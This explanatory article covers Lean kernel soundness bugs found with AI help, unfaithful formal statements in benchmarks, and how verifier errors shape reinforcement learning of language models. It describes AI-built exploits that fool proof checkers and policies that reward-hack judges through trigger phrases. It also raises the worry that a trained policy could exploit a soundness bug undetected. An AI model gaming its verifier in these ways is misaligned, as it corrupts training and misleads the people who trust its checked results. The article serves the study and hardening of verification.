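Kumar had made the file with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura describes what followed in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, then released it as version 4.32.2.

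The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. Some parameters of the original don't appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked that they made sense. Lean's front end, which turns source code into input for the kernel, does check them, but the file contained a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

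Comparator is meant to stop this kind of malicious submission, but according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug worked against Comparator too. The faulty definition survived export, and Comparator then passed it to the same official kernel.

The bug didn't affect nanoda, which checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped. But the older copy of nanoda had an unrelated fault, a missing check on a different kind of expression. Kumar's file exploited this fault with an expression in the position that the official kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix had been available for about a week.

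According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the two faults surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

### How much a second kernel helps

The file passed both checkers only because each had a separate fault. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it on 25 July, and from 28 July the current official kernel rejected it too. The case supports checking important proofs with independent kernels, as long as both are up to date.

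A second kernel protects better against accidents than against a deliberate search. If two kernels each accepted one invalid proof in a million, independently and at random, both would accept the same invalid proof only once in a trillion. But someone trying to fool both can look for a fault in each kernel separately and combine the two in one file, so the second kernel may only double the work. Many pairs of faults probably can't be combined. The official kernel's fault was unusually easy to combine with another because it left a position in the file that could hold anything.

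Developers often keep a training harness on one version of Lean for a long time, as DeepSeek did with 4.9.0, so the harness retains bugs that have since become public. A developer who can't upgrade the harness could still export a sample of the accepted proofs and check them with a current kernel.

In a second case, from August, the independent checker nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as Lean's official kernel, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026). Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must stop people from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could yield 0 and another 1, and their equality would imply 0 = 1. The official kernel sometimes failed to recognise a proof, and then it skipped this safeguard.

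Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have this bug. That is surprising, because the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as a direct derivative of the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It did have the Collatz bug in July, because it had copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types. The independent checker had the check that lean4lean lacked in July, but it had the August bug, which lean4lean probably avoided. Separate authorship makes shared mistakes less likely, but two programmers who implement the same difficult rule can still make the same mistake.

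### Searching for bugs with language models

Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug that summer, also with the help of AI (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July, three days before Kumar published the Collatz file. The kernel rejected undefined variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but did not check for them in a less common kind of declaration. A malicious program could exploit this only by running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

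In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another bug, which the company's internal models had found. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons to save time, so its answer to a new comparison could depend on the order of the earlier ones. An OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits, both of which nanoda rejects. The models also produced an exploit for the bug that nanoda shared.

The table lists five of the official kernel's bugs from that summer, with a check that would have caught each one.

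| Fault in the official kernel | Release with the fix | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables in one kind of declaration | 22 July | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | Current nanoda |
| Comparisons that depended on their order | 21 August | nanoda |
| Proofs not recognised as proofs | 21 August | Probably lean4lean |
| Memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | 21 August | nanoda |

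According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), five fixes repaired soundness problems, including the first two in the table, and two of the five problems affected users of Comparator. Adding the last three in the table brings the total to at least eight soundness problems in 30 days. This total excludes an outdated arithmetic library that could also produce wrong results in rare cases. Trail of Bits's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to light in September, used a fault outside the kernel.

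### Rare faults, or a faster search

On a reassuring view of these events, soundness bugs are rare, hard to trigger and quickly fixed. Several of the eight required a malicious program running in the kernel's own process. De Moura also stresses that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in the logic that Lean implements. Programmers can add a missing check in an afternoon, but a contradiction in the logic could cast doubt on every theorem in Mathlib.

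The line between the two is less clear for nested inductive types. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal methods specialists who write as Max and Thomas discuss the case. Thomas says these types are still being researched, and would like a complete mathematical description of Lean's rules, which are currently defined implicitly by whatever the kernel accepts. Without that description, it can be hard to say whether the kernel has broken a rule.

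The rate of eight fixes in a month depends on how hard people were looking as well as how many bugs there were. It is still high for a program whose main virtue is being small enough to trust, and it may mean that capable models now find such faults faster than people did, which would be worrying. These faults were in old code and were found by a new kind of search. Each fix leaves fewer faults to find, unless it adds one. If equally intensive searching found few or no new faults over a long period, that would be good evidence that the kernel had improved.

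Max and Thomas have a $256 bet, which Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is wrong, and experienced Lean users who examine it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be either a bug or a subtly wrong theorem statement. Max expects reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat in Lean, and wonders whether reward hacking first exposed some of the bugs that OpenAI reported. There is no public evidence that it did.

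Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but bets that people will catch them. The fake Collatz proof was easy to expose. If a reviewer writes out its faulty definition as ordinary source code, the front end rejects it. Max says everyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

### Testing kernels and proving them correct

In January 2026, Breitner announced a public test of Lean checkers in the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*. The arena runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject and how fast they are. New bugs are added as tests, and these now include the Collatz bug. The results on the arena's page *Test "nested-unused-param"* show that Lean 4.28.0 accepts the invalid proof, so the bug was already several versions old when Kumar's file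 appeared.

In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including some written in COBOL and TeX. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. A checker by Breitner, which first translates inductive types into simpler ones, did the same. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Some of the six have related names and may share code, but the overlap is another sign that checkers tend to fail in the same difficult places.

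A perfect score covers only known kinds of mistake, and the official kernel passes partly because its developers have fixed the bugs that became tests. nanoda also rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but the arena's page *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the test software counts any failure by nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

A mathematical proof that a kernel follows its rules would cover inputs that nobody has thought to test. The kernel lean4lean is written in Lean itself so that its developers can construct such a proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof of correctness for parts of the kernel, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug. According to Thomas, nested inductive types are among the last areas that the developers still have to formalize, so the existing proof did not cover the code behind the Collatz bug. At present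 lean4lean also rejects seven of the arena's 150 valid proofs.

Even a finished proof that Lean's kernel is correct would be checked by Lean itself, so a soundness bug could in principle let a false proof through. Independent checkers reduce that risk. Lean also cannot prove its own logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof can show that the kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic, but confidence in those rules has to come from elsewhere.

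Until such a proof exists, much depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Thomas's case for optimism is strongest for a short file about a famous conjecture. Thomas worries more about an exploit buried in a very large file, since a model can write 100 million lines of code. Human review is even harder during training, because a round like DeepSeek's produces 8,192 proofs, most of which nobody will read. A policy that had found a soundness bug could use it on ordinary theorems that attract no attention.

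## When the formal statement is not the intended problem

Even a bug-free kernel certifies only the formal statement it is given. If that statement differs from the intended problem, a valid proof solves the wrong problem. This can happen without cheating, because the mistake is usually already in the file when the policy starts the proof.

### What "the maximum is c" has to say

The example problem asks for a number, so it isn't yet a theorem. Somebody first has to propose an answer c and then state "the maximum is c" as a theorem. *Conjecturing* (2025) gives a simpler case, "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?", which in Lean becomes a set of hypotheses with no conclusion to prove.

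If the translator writes only that xy(72 − 3x − 4y) never exceeds c in the allowed region, both c = 1152 and c = 2000 are provable. If the translator writes only that the expression equals c somewhere in the region, solution B's answer of 55296/49 is provable. If the statement includes both conditions, only c = 1152 is provable.

Chen and colleagues use this same problem as a case study, and in their Lean version the claim to prove is that the supremum of the expression's values is 1152. The supremum of a set is its least upper bound, which the set need not contain. For example, 3x + 4y has a supremum of 72 in the allowed region but no maximum, because the problem requires 3x + 4y to be less than 72. The Lean version is therefore slightly weaker than the question, which does no harm here because the proof also shows that (8, 6) gives 1152. But if the question had asked for the largest value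 of 3x + 4y, the same style of translation would have made the wrong answer 72 provable.

The supremum can also cause an error, because Mathlib defines it for every set of real numbers and gives it the value 0 when the set has no upper bound. Suppose the translator forgot to say that x and y are positive. At x = y = −t the expression is t²(72 + 7t), which grows without limit as t grows. Lean would then accept a proof that the "maximum" is 0, and nobody could prove that it is 1152.

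### Common faults

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, even where the operation makes no sense, so division by zero returns a default value of 0. The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a proof of it with x = 0. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is also 0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in the benchmark FormalMath whose Lean version is false because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and M contains the same numbers except 1. So M lies inside N, as the benchmark's theorem says. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative.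 This makes b² − 4b equal 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so N starts at 5 and no longer contains 2, which is still in M.

Dividing natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder. One problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In the Lean version, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so a prover could prove that the answer is 9 but not that it is 5.

A missing hypothesis can make a theorem false or trivial. One olympiad problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorial problems, is to prove that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the theorem was false.

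An exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, became trivial when translated into Lean. It asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The Lean version didn't require p to be a prime divisor of 312, so a prover could choose p = 5, for which the subgroup has only one element and is automatically normal.

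It can be hard to tell whether a missing hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' leading example is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map on a vector space, whose Lean version omits the hypothesis that the space is finite-dimensional. The theorem is true without this hypothesis, although they say it is needed. It follows from the fact that every subspace has a complement, which also holds in infinite dimensions if we assume the axiom of choice, as Mathlib does. The Lean version is therefore a more general theorem than the exercise.

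A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuous, because any conclusion follows from them. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" as "no number smaller than N is a period". But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. No word satisfies the hypotheses, so a prover could derive the conclusion without any combinatorics. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement.

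Translators also drop parts of questions. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases in which equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including forks and ports, they covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs that scan each statement for risky patterns. For instance, when a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the denominator isn't zero, and flags the division if it fails.

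The programs reported 4,833 findings. Lean could certify the fault in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of the certified faults (199) were axioms in ProverBench files, and 79 were certified by counterexamples.

The 4,833 warnings do not mean that nearly half of the 10,000 problems are faulty. miniF2F appears seven times among the 13 versions, so one bad statement can be counted several times, and a single statement can trigger several warnings. Many warnings are also false. A manual check of 55 warnings from ProverBench found that 13 were harmless, usually because something elsewhere in the file already ruled out the bad case. The programs also miss any fault that leaves no suspicious pattern, such as the omission of half a question.

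To find errors in meaning, the team asked language models to compare each Lean statement with the original problem. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 91% and 24%. Models like these can shorten the list of statements a person has to read, but they can't replace human review.

Some faults lower benchmark scores and others raise them. The team corrected 20 problems with certified faults by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Weakened statements raise scores instead. The provers the team tested scored lower on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence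 that the statements are sound.

### Letting a model write the statement

Training requires far more formal statements than people can write, so developers use autoformalization. In a typical pipeline, one model translates the problem and a proposed answer into Lean. Lean then compiles the statement with a placeholder for the proof, an LLM judge decides whether the statement matches the problem, and a prover tries to prove it. Lean checks that the statement compiles and that the proof is valid, but only the LLM judge checks that the statement matches the problem, which brings back the errors that Lean was supposed to remove.

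According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), pipelines that produce training data for provers also check for contradictory hypotheses. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes methods that translate the Lean statement back into English before judging it, or split it into components and judge each one, but these methods still rely on a language model for the final judgment.

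Weakened theorems are easier to prove, so they can make up a larger share of the prover's successes than of the statements the judge passes. Suppose a judge passes 100 statements of hard problems, 10 of which are too weak. If the prover succeeds on 5% of the faithful statements and 90% of the weak ones, it proves 4.5 faithful statements and 9 weak ones on average. Two thirds of its proofs are of the wrong theorem, although only a tenth of the statements were too weak.

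*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports how many of the statements proved by a 4-billion-parameter prover were unfaithful to the original problem. Among proved statements that came from correct answers, 9.6% were unfaithful on MATH-500, 75.0% on the 2024 AIME and 87.5% on the 2025 AIME. The two AIME percentages are rough because the prover could prove only a handful of those statements.

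### JURY-RL

JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues' method, replaces the answer key with a pipeline of this kind. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A translator writes up to eight Lean statements of the problem with that answer, a checking model selects one it rates as faithful, and a prover gets 16 attempts. If the prover succeeds, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

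If the prover fails, the answer may be wrong, or the theorem may just be too hard. The method then slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the answer with the most support among the remaining solutions. When the team instead rewarded the most common answer in these cases, the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on AIME problems fell to zero.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an LLM judge with 72 billion parameters. However, the pipeline accepted fewer of the right answers (88.0% compared with 96.1%). Chen and colleagues attribute its wrong acceptances mainly to the translation and the checking model, and their evidence supports this. Raising the number of proof attempts from one to 16 increased the share of right answers accepted from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85%. About a fifth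 of the statements that the checking model passed on two outside test sets were unfaithful.

The team's LLM judge also got the example problem wrong. It assumed that x = y, as solution B did, and misjudged the correct answer of 1152, which the Lean pipeline proved.

Despite the errors, training worked almost as well as with true answers. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, five of them mathematical.

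| Policy | True answers | JURY-RL | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.56 | 35.40 | 33.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.53 | 31.85 | 30.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 43.90 | 41.61 |

One likely reason is that the policy in JURY-RL has little control over translation errors. In LongCat's training, the policy could edit the Lean file, but in JURY-RL a separate model writes the formal statement from the problem and the answer. The policy can therefore exploit a bad translation only by more often giving the answer that the translation happens to make provable.

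However, JURY-RL has the main limitation of answer matching. Once Lean has proved that 1152 is the maximum, solution A earns the same reward as the AM-GM proof.

### Magenta

In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that solves problems without any training. A model called the reasoner proposes a solution and an answer, and another model translates the problem and answer into Lean. A statement judge must approve the translation before a prover starts work. The judge is instructed not to solve the problem, and to approve a statement that faithfully expresses a wrong answer. If the proof fails, another judge decides whether the fault is in the Lean code, which goes back to the prover, or in the mathematics, which goes back to the reasoner.

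A 2026 AIME problem asks how many rearrangements of six objects return every object to its place after six applications. The reasoner misread this as seven applications and answered 1. The translator correctly wrote six applications but kept the answer 1, and the judge rightly approved the resulting theorem, although it was false. The prover then wrote a proof of the version with seven applications, which didn't match the approved statement. The problem went back to the reasoner, which found the right answer, 396, and Lean accepted a proof of it.

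Magenta solved all 93 problems from the 2025 AIME, the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT competition with each of four reasoners. With the statement judge, a smaller version of the pipeline returned proofs for 19 of the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, and all 19 answers were right. Without the judge, it returned only 11 proofs, and 5 of the answers were wrong. Three of those five proofs were of theorems that were weakened or had the answer built in, one left out an essential part of the problem, and one mistranslated the geometry.

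Removing the judge also reduced the number of proofs because the pipeline then kept the first statement that compiled, even if it was unprovable. That happened often, since the judge rejected 67% of the statements that compiled.

The perfect record with the judge covers only whether the answers were right, and a formal statement can contain the right answer without being faithful to the problem. A theorem that proves only that the expression never exceeds 1152 would count as a success by this measure, even though it doesn't show that the expression can equal 1152.

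### How often statement judges are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) directly compared LLM judges of formal statements with people. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, with access to library search and Lean's error messages. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Of the translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed.

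An expert read a sample of 70 translations that had passed and found 67 of them faithful. Three reviewers read all 67 translations that had compiled but not passed, and by majority vote judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. So this pair of judges rarely approved an unfaithful translation, but about a fifth of the translations they rejected were faithful.

Most of the agent's gain in compiling came from access to Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily change the statement's meaning.

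With newer translators, the judge makes more mistakes than the translator. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 compiling statements by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review found translation errors in only 4 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it assessed some of its own work. Evidence from Lean is harder to dispute. It proved nine pairs of statements equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

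Other judges accept more unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested one on 1,487 statements, and its reported figures imply that the judge accepted about 13% of the unfaithful statements and rejected about 20% of the faithful ones. The judge flagged 78 of the 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of those 78 were. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a smaller study of logic problems, found that an LLM judge caught invented facts but missed subtler changes to the premises.

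Lean can settle some cases without a judge, by refuting a statement or deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses. It did so for 47 of the *ProofPatch* statements. The LLM judge's verdict differed from Lean's on seven of them, and the reference labels matched Lean's result on five of those seven. Even when the team also counted weaker evidence from Lean, this method exposed only 8.1% of the unfaithful statements, because most bad translations are consistent and many are true.

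### Open problems in the wrong form

People make these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, including 1,642 open research problems. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and 2,144 small test theorems check whether definitions behave as expected. Even so, contributors have had to fix 291 unfaithful statements, equal to about 4% of the collection, and that counts only the faults somebody has noticed.

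Some topics carry less risk of mistranslation than others. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test on conjectures about integer sequences, points out that such conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement about more complicated objects depends on a long chain of Mathlib definitions, and a translator can misuse any of them.

Automated provers are good at finding the faults. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the formal statements in the collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find that the statement was wrong. A success is therefore a reason to suspect the statement until somebody has compared it with the source.

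Sometimes the original problem is itself misstated. Paul Erdős left assumptions unstated in many of his problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Attempts to write the problem in Lean exposed this gap and others, and led to a corrected version in ordinary language.

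An AI system solved an unintended version of Erdős Problem 124. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Harmonic's system Aristotle, which proved it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the statement as weaker than Erdős intended, and say nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial. Erdős had published the problem three times but twice omitted a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result. The Lean statement also contained an extra condition by mistake, but the proof didn't use it.

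Other errors in the Erdős collection were ordinary slips. The statement of Problem 56 lacked hypotheses, and the statement of Problem 480 required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. Aletheia worked without Lean but had the same difficulty, since 50 of its 63 technically correct answers didn't address the question Erdős meant to ask.

A statement that experts have written and reviewed in advance gives much better protection, because nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced in 2026, a formal proof confirmed the counterexample against the version of the conjecture already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI likewise used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

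### Should benchmarks test judges on statements?

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as QEDBench measure the wrong thing, because if a proof can be formalized, Lean can check it deterministically and for free, and nobody needs to know how well a language model grades proofs. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one somebody meant. Miranda therefore recommends testing judges on whether formal statements match the intended ones. A mistake there leads to a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which Miranda considers worse than no proof.

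The argument applies only if the proof can be formalized. Recent results make this more plausible than it was when Miranda wrote in June 2026. The Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results are research mathematics with formal proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, 17 of which had been solved by late October. It links to Lean proofs of its own solutions where it has published them.

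But some proofs rely on theories that Mathlib doesn't contain, and somebody would have to formalize those first. Feng and colleagues gave this as one reason for grading Aletheia's answers by hand. A failed attempt may mean that the proof is wrong, or only that the translator or prover wasn't good enough. "For free" leaves out the work of writing the formal proof, and the soundness bugs of summer 2026 show that Miranda is too confident in saying that the kernel can't be wrong.

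Lean users debated the same choice months earlier in the online discussion *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026). Joseph Myers wrote that formalization could help separate Aletheia's flawed proofs from its technically correct ones, but not decide whether a correct proof had shown anything interesting. When Asher expressed surprise that people had graded the answers, Kevin Barreto, who had pushed for formalizing them, replied that the proposal had failed because of the effort needed to check the statements. Barreto's account supports Miranda's view that judging statements is the unavoidable part, but also shows that it can take so much effort that people choose to grade proofs instead.

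A formal proof may also not follow the informal one. If a student or a policy submits solution A, a Lean proof that the maximum is 1152 doesn't show that the solution's symmetry argument was complete. Translating the argument step by step doesn't solve this, because the translator may correct its mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by making steps in mathematical solutions invalid and asking models to translate them into Lean. A faithful translation should be false, so a prover can prove its negation. But translators, including one called Goedel, often produced a true statement, apparently by correcting the mistake without flagging it.

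Checking whether a formal proof follows the original argument therefore requires another judge. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements* and has language models score each formal proof on five points, including whether it covers the original steps and relies on the same earlier results. Magenta produced formal proofs for all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but some of the written solutions left out parts of the argument, so Leang and colleagues added a judge to compare each written solution with its Lean proof.

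## What verifier errors do to the model being trained

Every kind of verifier makes mistakes. High error rates have barely harmed some training runs, while a single loophole has caused others to collapse. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors are random or exploitable.

### One wrong proof in a group of eight

In GRPO, a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight proofs of a theorem, of which two are valid, and the verifier passes both valid proofs and one of the six wrong ones. The scores are three 1s and five 0s, with mean 0.375 and standard deviation 0.484. Each passed proof gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others gets about −0.77, so the update reinforces the wrong proof that passed as much as it reinforces each valid one.

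Without the mistake, each valid proof would have got +1.73 and each of the six wrong ones −0.58, so the false positive also weakens the push towards the valid proofs by about a quarter. If all eight proofs had been wrong, the one that passed would have got +2.65.

### Random errors and the number J

Over many groups, such mistakes might average out. Suppose that the verifier's errors are random, so that it passes every wrong solution with the same probability f (the false-positive rate) and rejects every correct one with the same probability m (the false-negative rate). A correct solution then scores 1 − m on average and a wrong one scores f. The difference is

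J = 1 − f − m,

which statisticians call Youden's index.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how GRPO responds to this difference. If p is the probability that the policy's solution is wrong, the average score is (1 − m) − Jp. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the scores' standard deviation, σ, which gives a correct solution an expected advantage of Jp/σ and a wrong one −J(1 − p)/σ. Training therefore makes wrong solutions rarer if J is above zero and more common if J is below zero. If J is zero, the verifier passes wrong solutions as often as correct ones, and the policy drifts without improving.

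GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the good proofs in QEDBench and 38% of the bad ones, so its J is about 0.53. In the earlier calculation with this judge, where 10% of the submitted proofs were correct, 79% of the proofs it passed were wrong. By the formula, training on its verdicts would still improve the policy if its errors were random, because a correct proof would have an average advantage of about +0.96 and a wrong one about −0.11, compared with +3 and −0.33 under a perfect verifier.

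To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, using groups of eight, and randomly changed the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows the results after 1,410 updates.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
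| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. According to the theory, when J is positive, noise slows learning but the policy eventually does as well as it would with a perfect verifier. The experiment was too short to show this. The prediction fails if the developer penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, because training then settles at a level that depends on J.

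J doesn't fully determine the speed of learning either. In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. One likely reason is that about 87% of the model's first attempts were wrong, so false positives make the scores within a group vary more than false negatives do, and GRPO divides by that variation. The gap between the advantages of correct and wrong solutions, averaged over all possible groups of eight, is about 0.60 with the false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives.

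### Why fluent errors are not random

This theory is too hopeful for judges, because their mistakes depend on features of the proof that a policy can learn to produce. Suppose that one in ten of the wrong proofs contains a phrase that the judge always accepts. If the judge's overall false-positive rate is still 38%, it must pass about 31% of the other wrong proofs. J is still 0.53, but with 10% of proofs correct, the average advantages are now:

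- +1.14 for wrong proofs with the phrase
- +0.96 for valid proofs
- −0.25 for other wrong proofs.

Training discourages wrong proofs on average, but it reinforces wrong proofs that contain the phrase more than anything else. If the phrase spread to every wrong proof, the false-positive rate would be 100% and J would be −0.09. The policy might also learn to put the phrase in its valid proofs, in which case every proof would pass and the policy would stop improving.

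Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes in a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and planted errors in the verifier. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer after training. Before training, it was right 20.6% of the time.

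| Verifier used in training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Passes any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any response that contains "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning and did far less damage than the trigger words. But rejecting half of the right answers at random lowered the final accuracy of another model, OLMo3-7B, from 93.5% to 80.0%.

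Rewarding the two words had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. It put "Certainly" at the start of a mostly sound calculation, but when it used "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then gave an arbitrary number as the program's output. Rewarding "python" therefore also reinforced a way of answering that didn't work.

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's "conditional advantage" as the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They trained models with various three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" had a negative conditional advantage and appeared in 12.8% of early responses. The model trained with it began repeating its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of early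 responses. The model trained with that phrase learned to answer correctly without it and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage, and accuracy stalled at 68%.

The "python" trigger did no harm when it worked only half the time, plausibly because a policy that can learn to be right more than 80% of the time eventually gets more reward from honest answers than from a trick that works 50% of the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. These results are less reassuring for hard proofs, where a policy may succeed honestly only 10% of the time and would get far more reward from a trick that works half the time.

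A verifier's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of how much it harmed the trained model. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted answers close to the true value so that it accepted errors on only one side, such as answers that were too high. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the verifier pushed them all in one direction.

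False negatives were much less dangerous because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned more slowly, but their accuracy still improved.

### Policies that found the weakness themselves

Real judges have triggers that nobody planted, unlike the ones Egashira and colleagues chose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a policy on MATH problems ten times with the same yes-or-no judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which became fixed within about 170 steps. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar collapse. Because all ten runs used the same judge, its error rate on a fixed test set couldn't have predicted which runs would fail. Chance probably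 played a large part, since a policy has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it.

Li and colleagues then trained the judge to reject the triggers they had found. Across ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, which suggests that a few runs with very high counts accounted for much of the original average. New searches still found tokens that caused false positives in the retrained judge.

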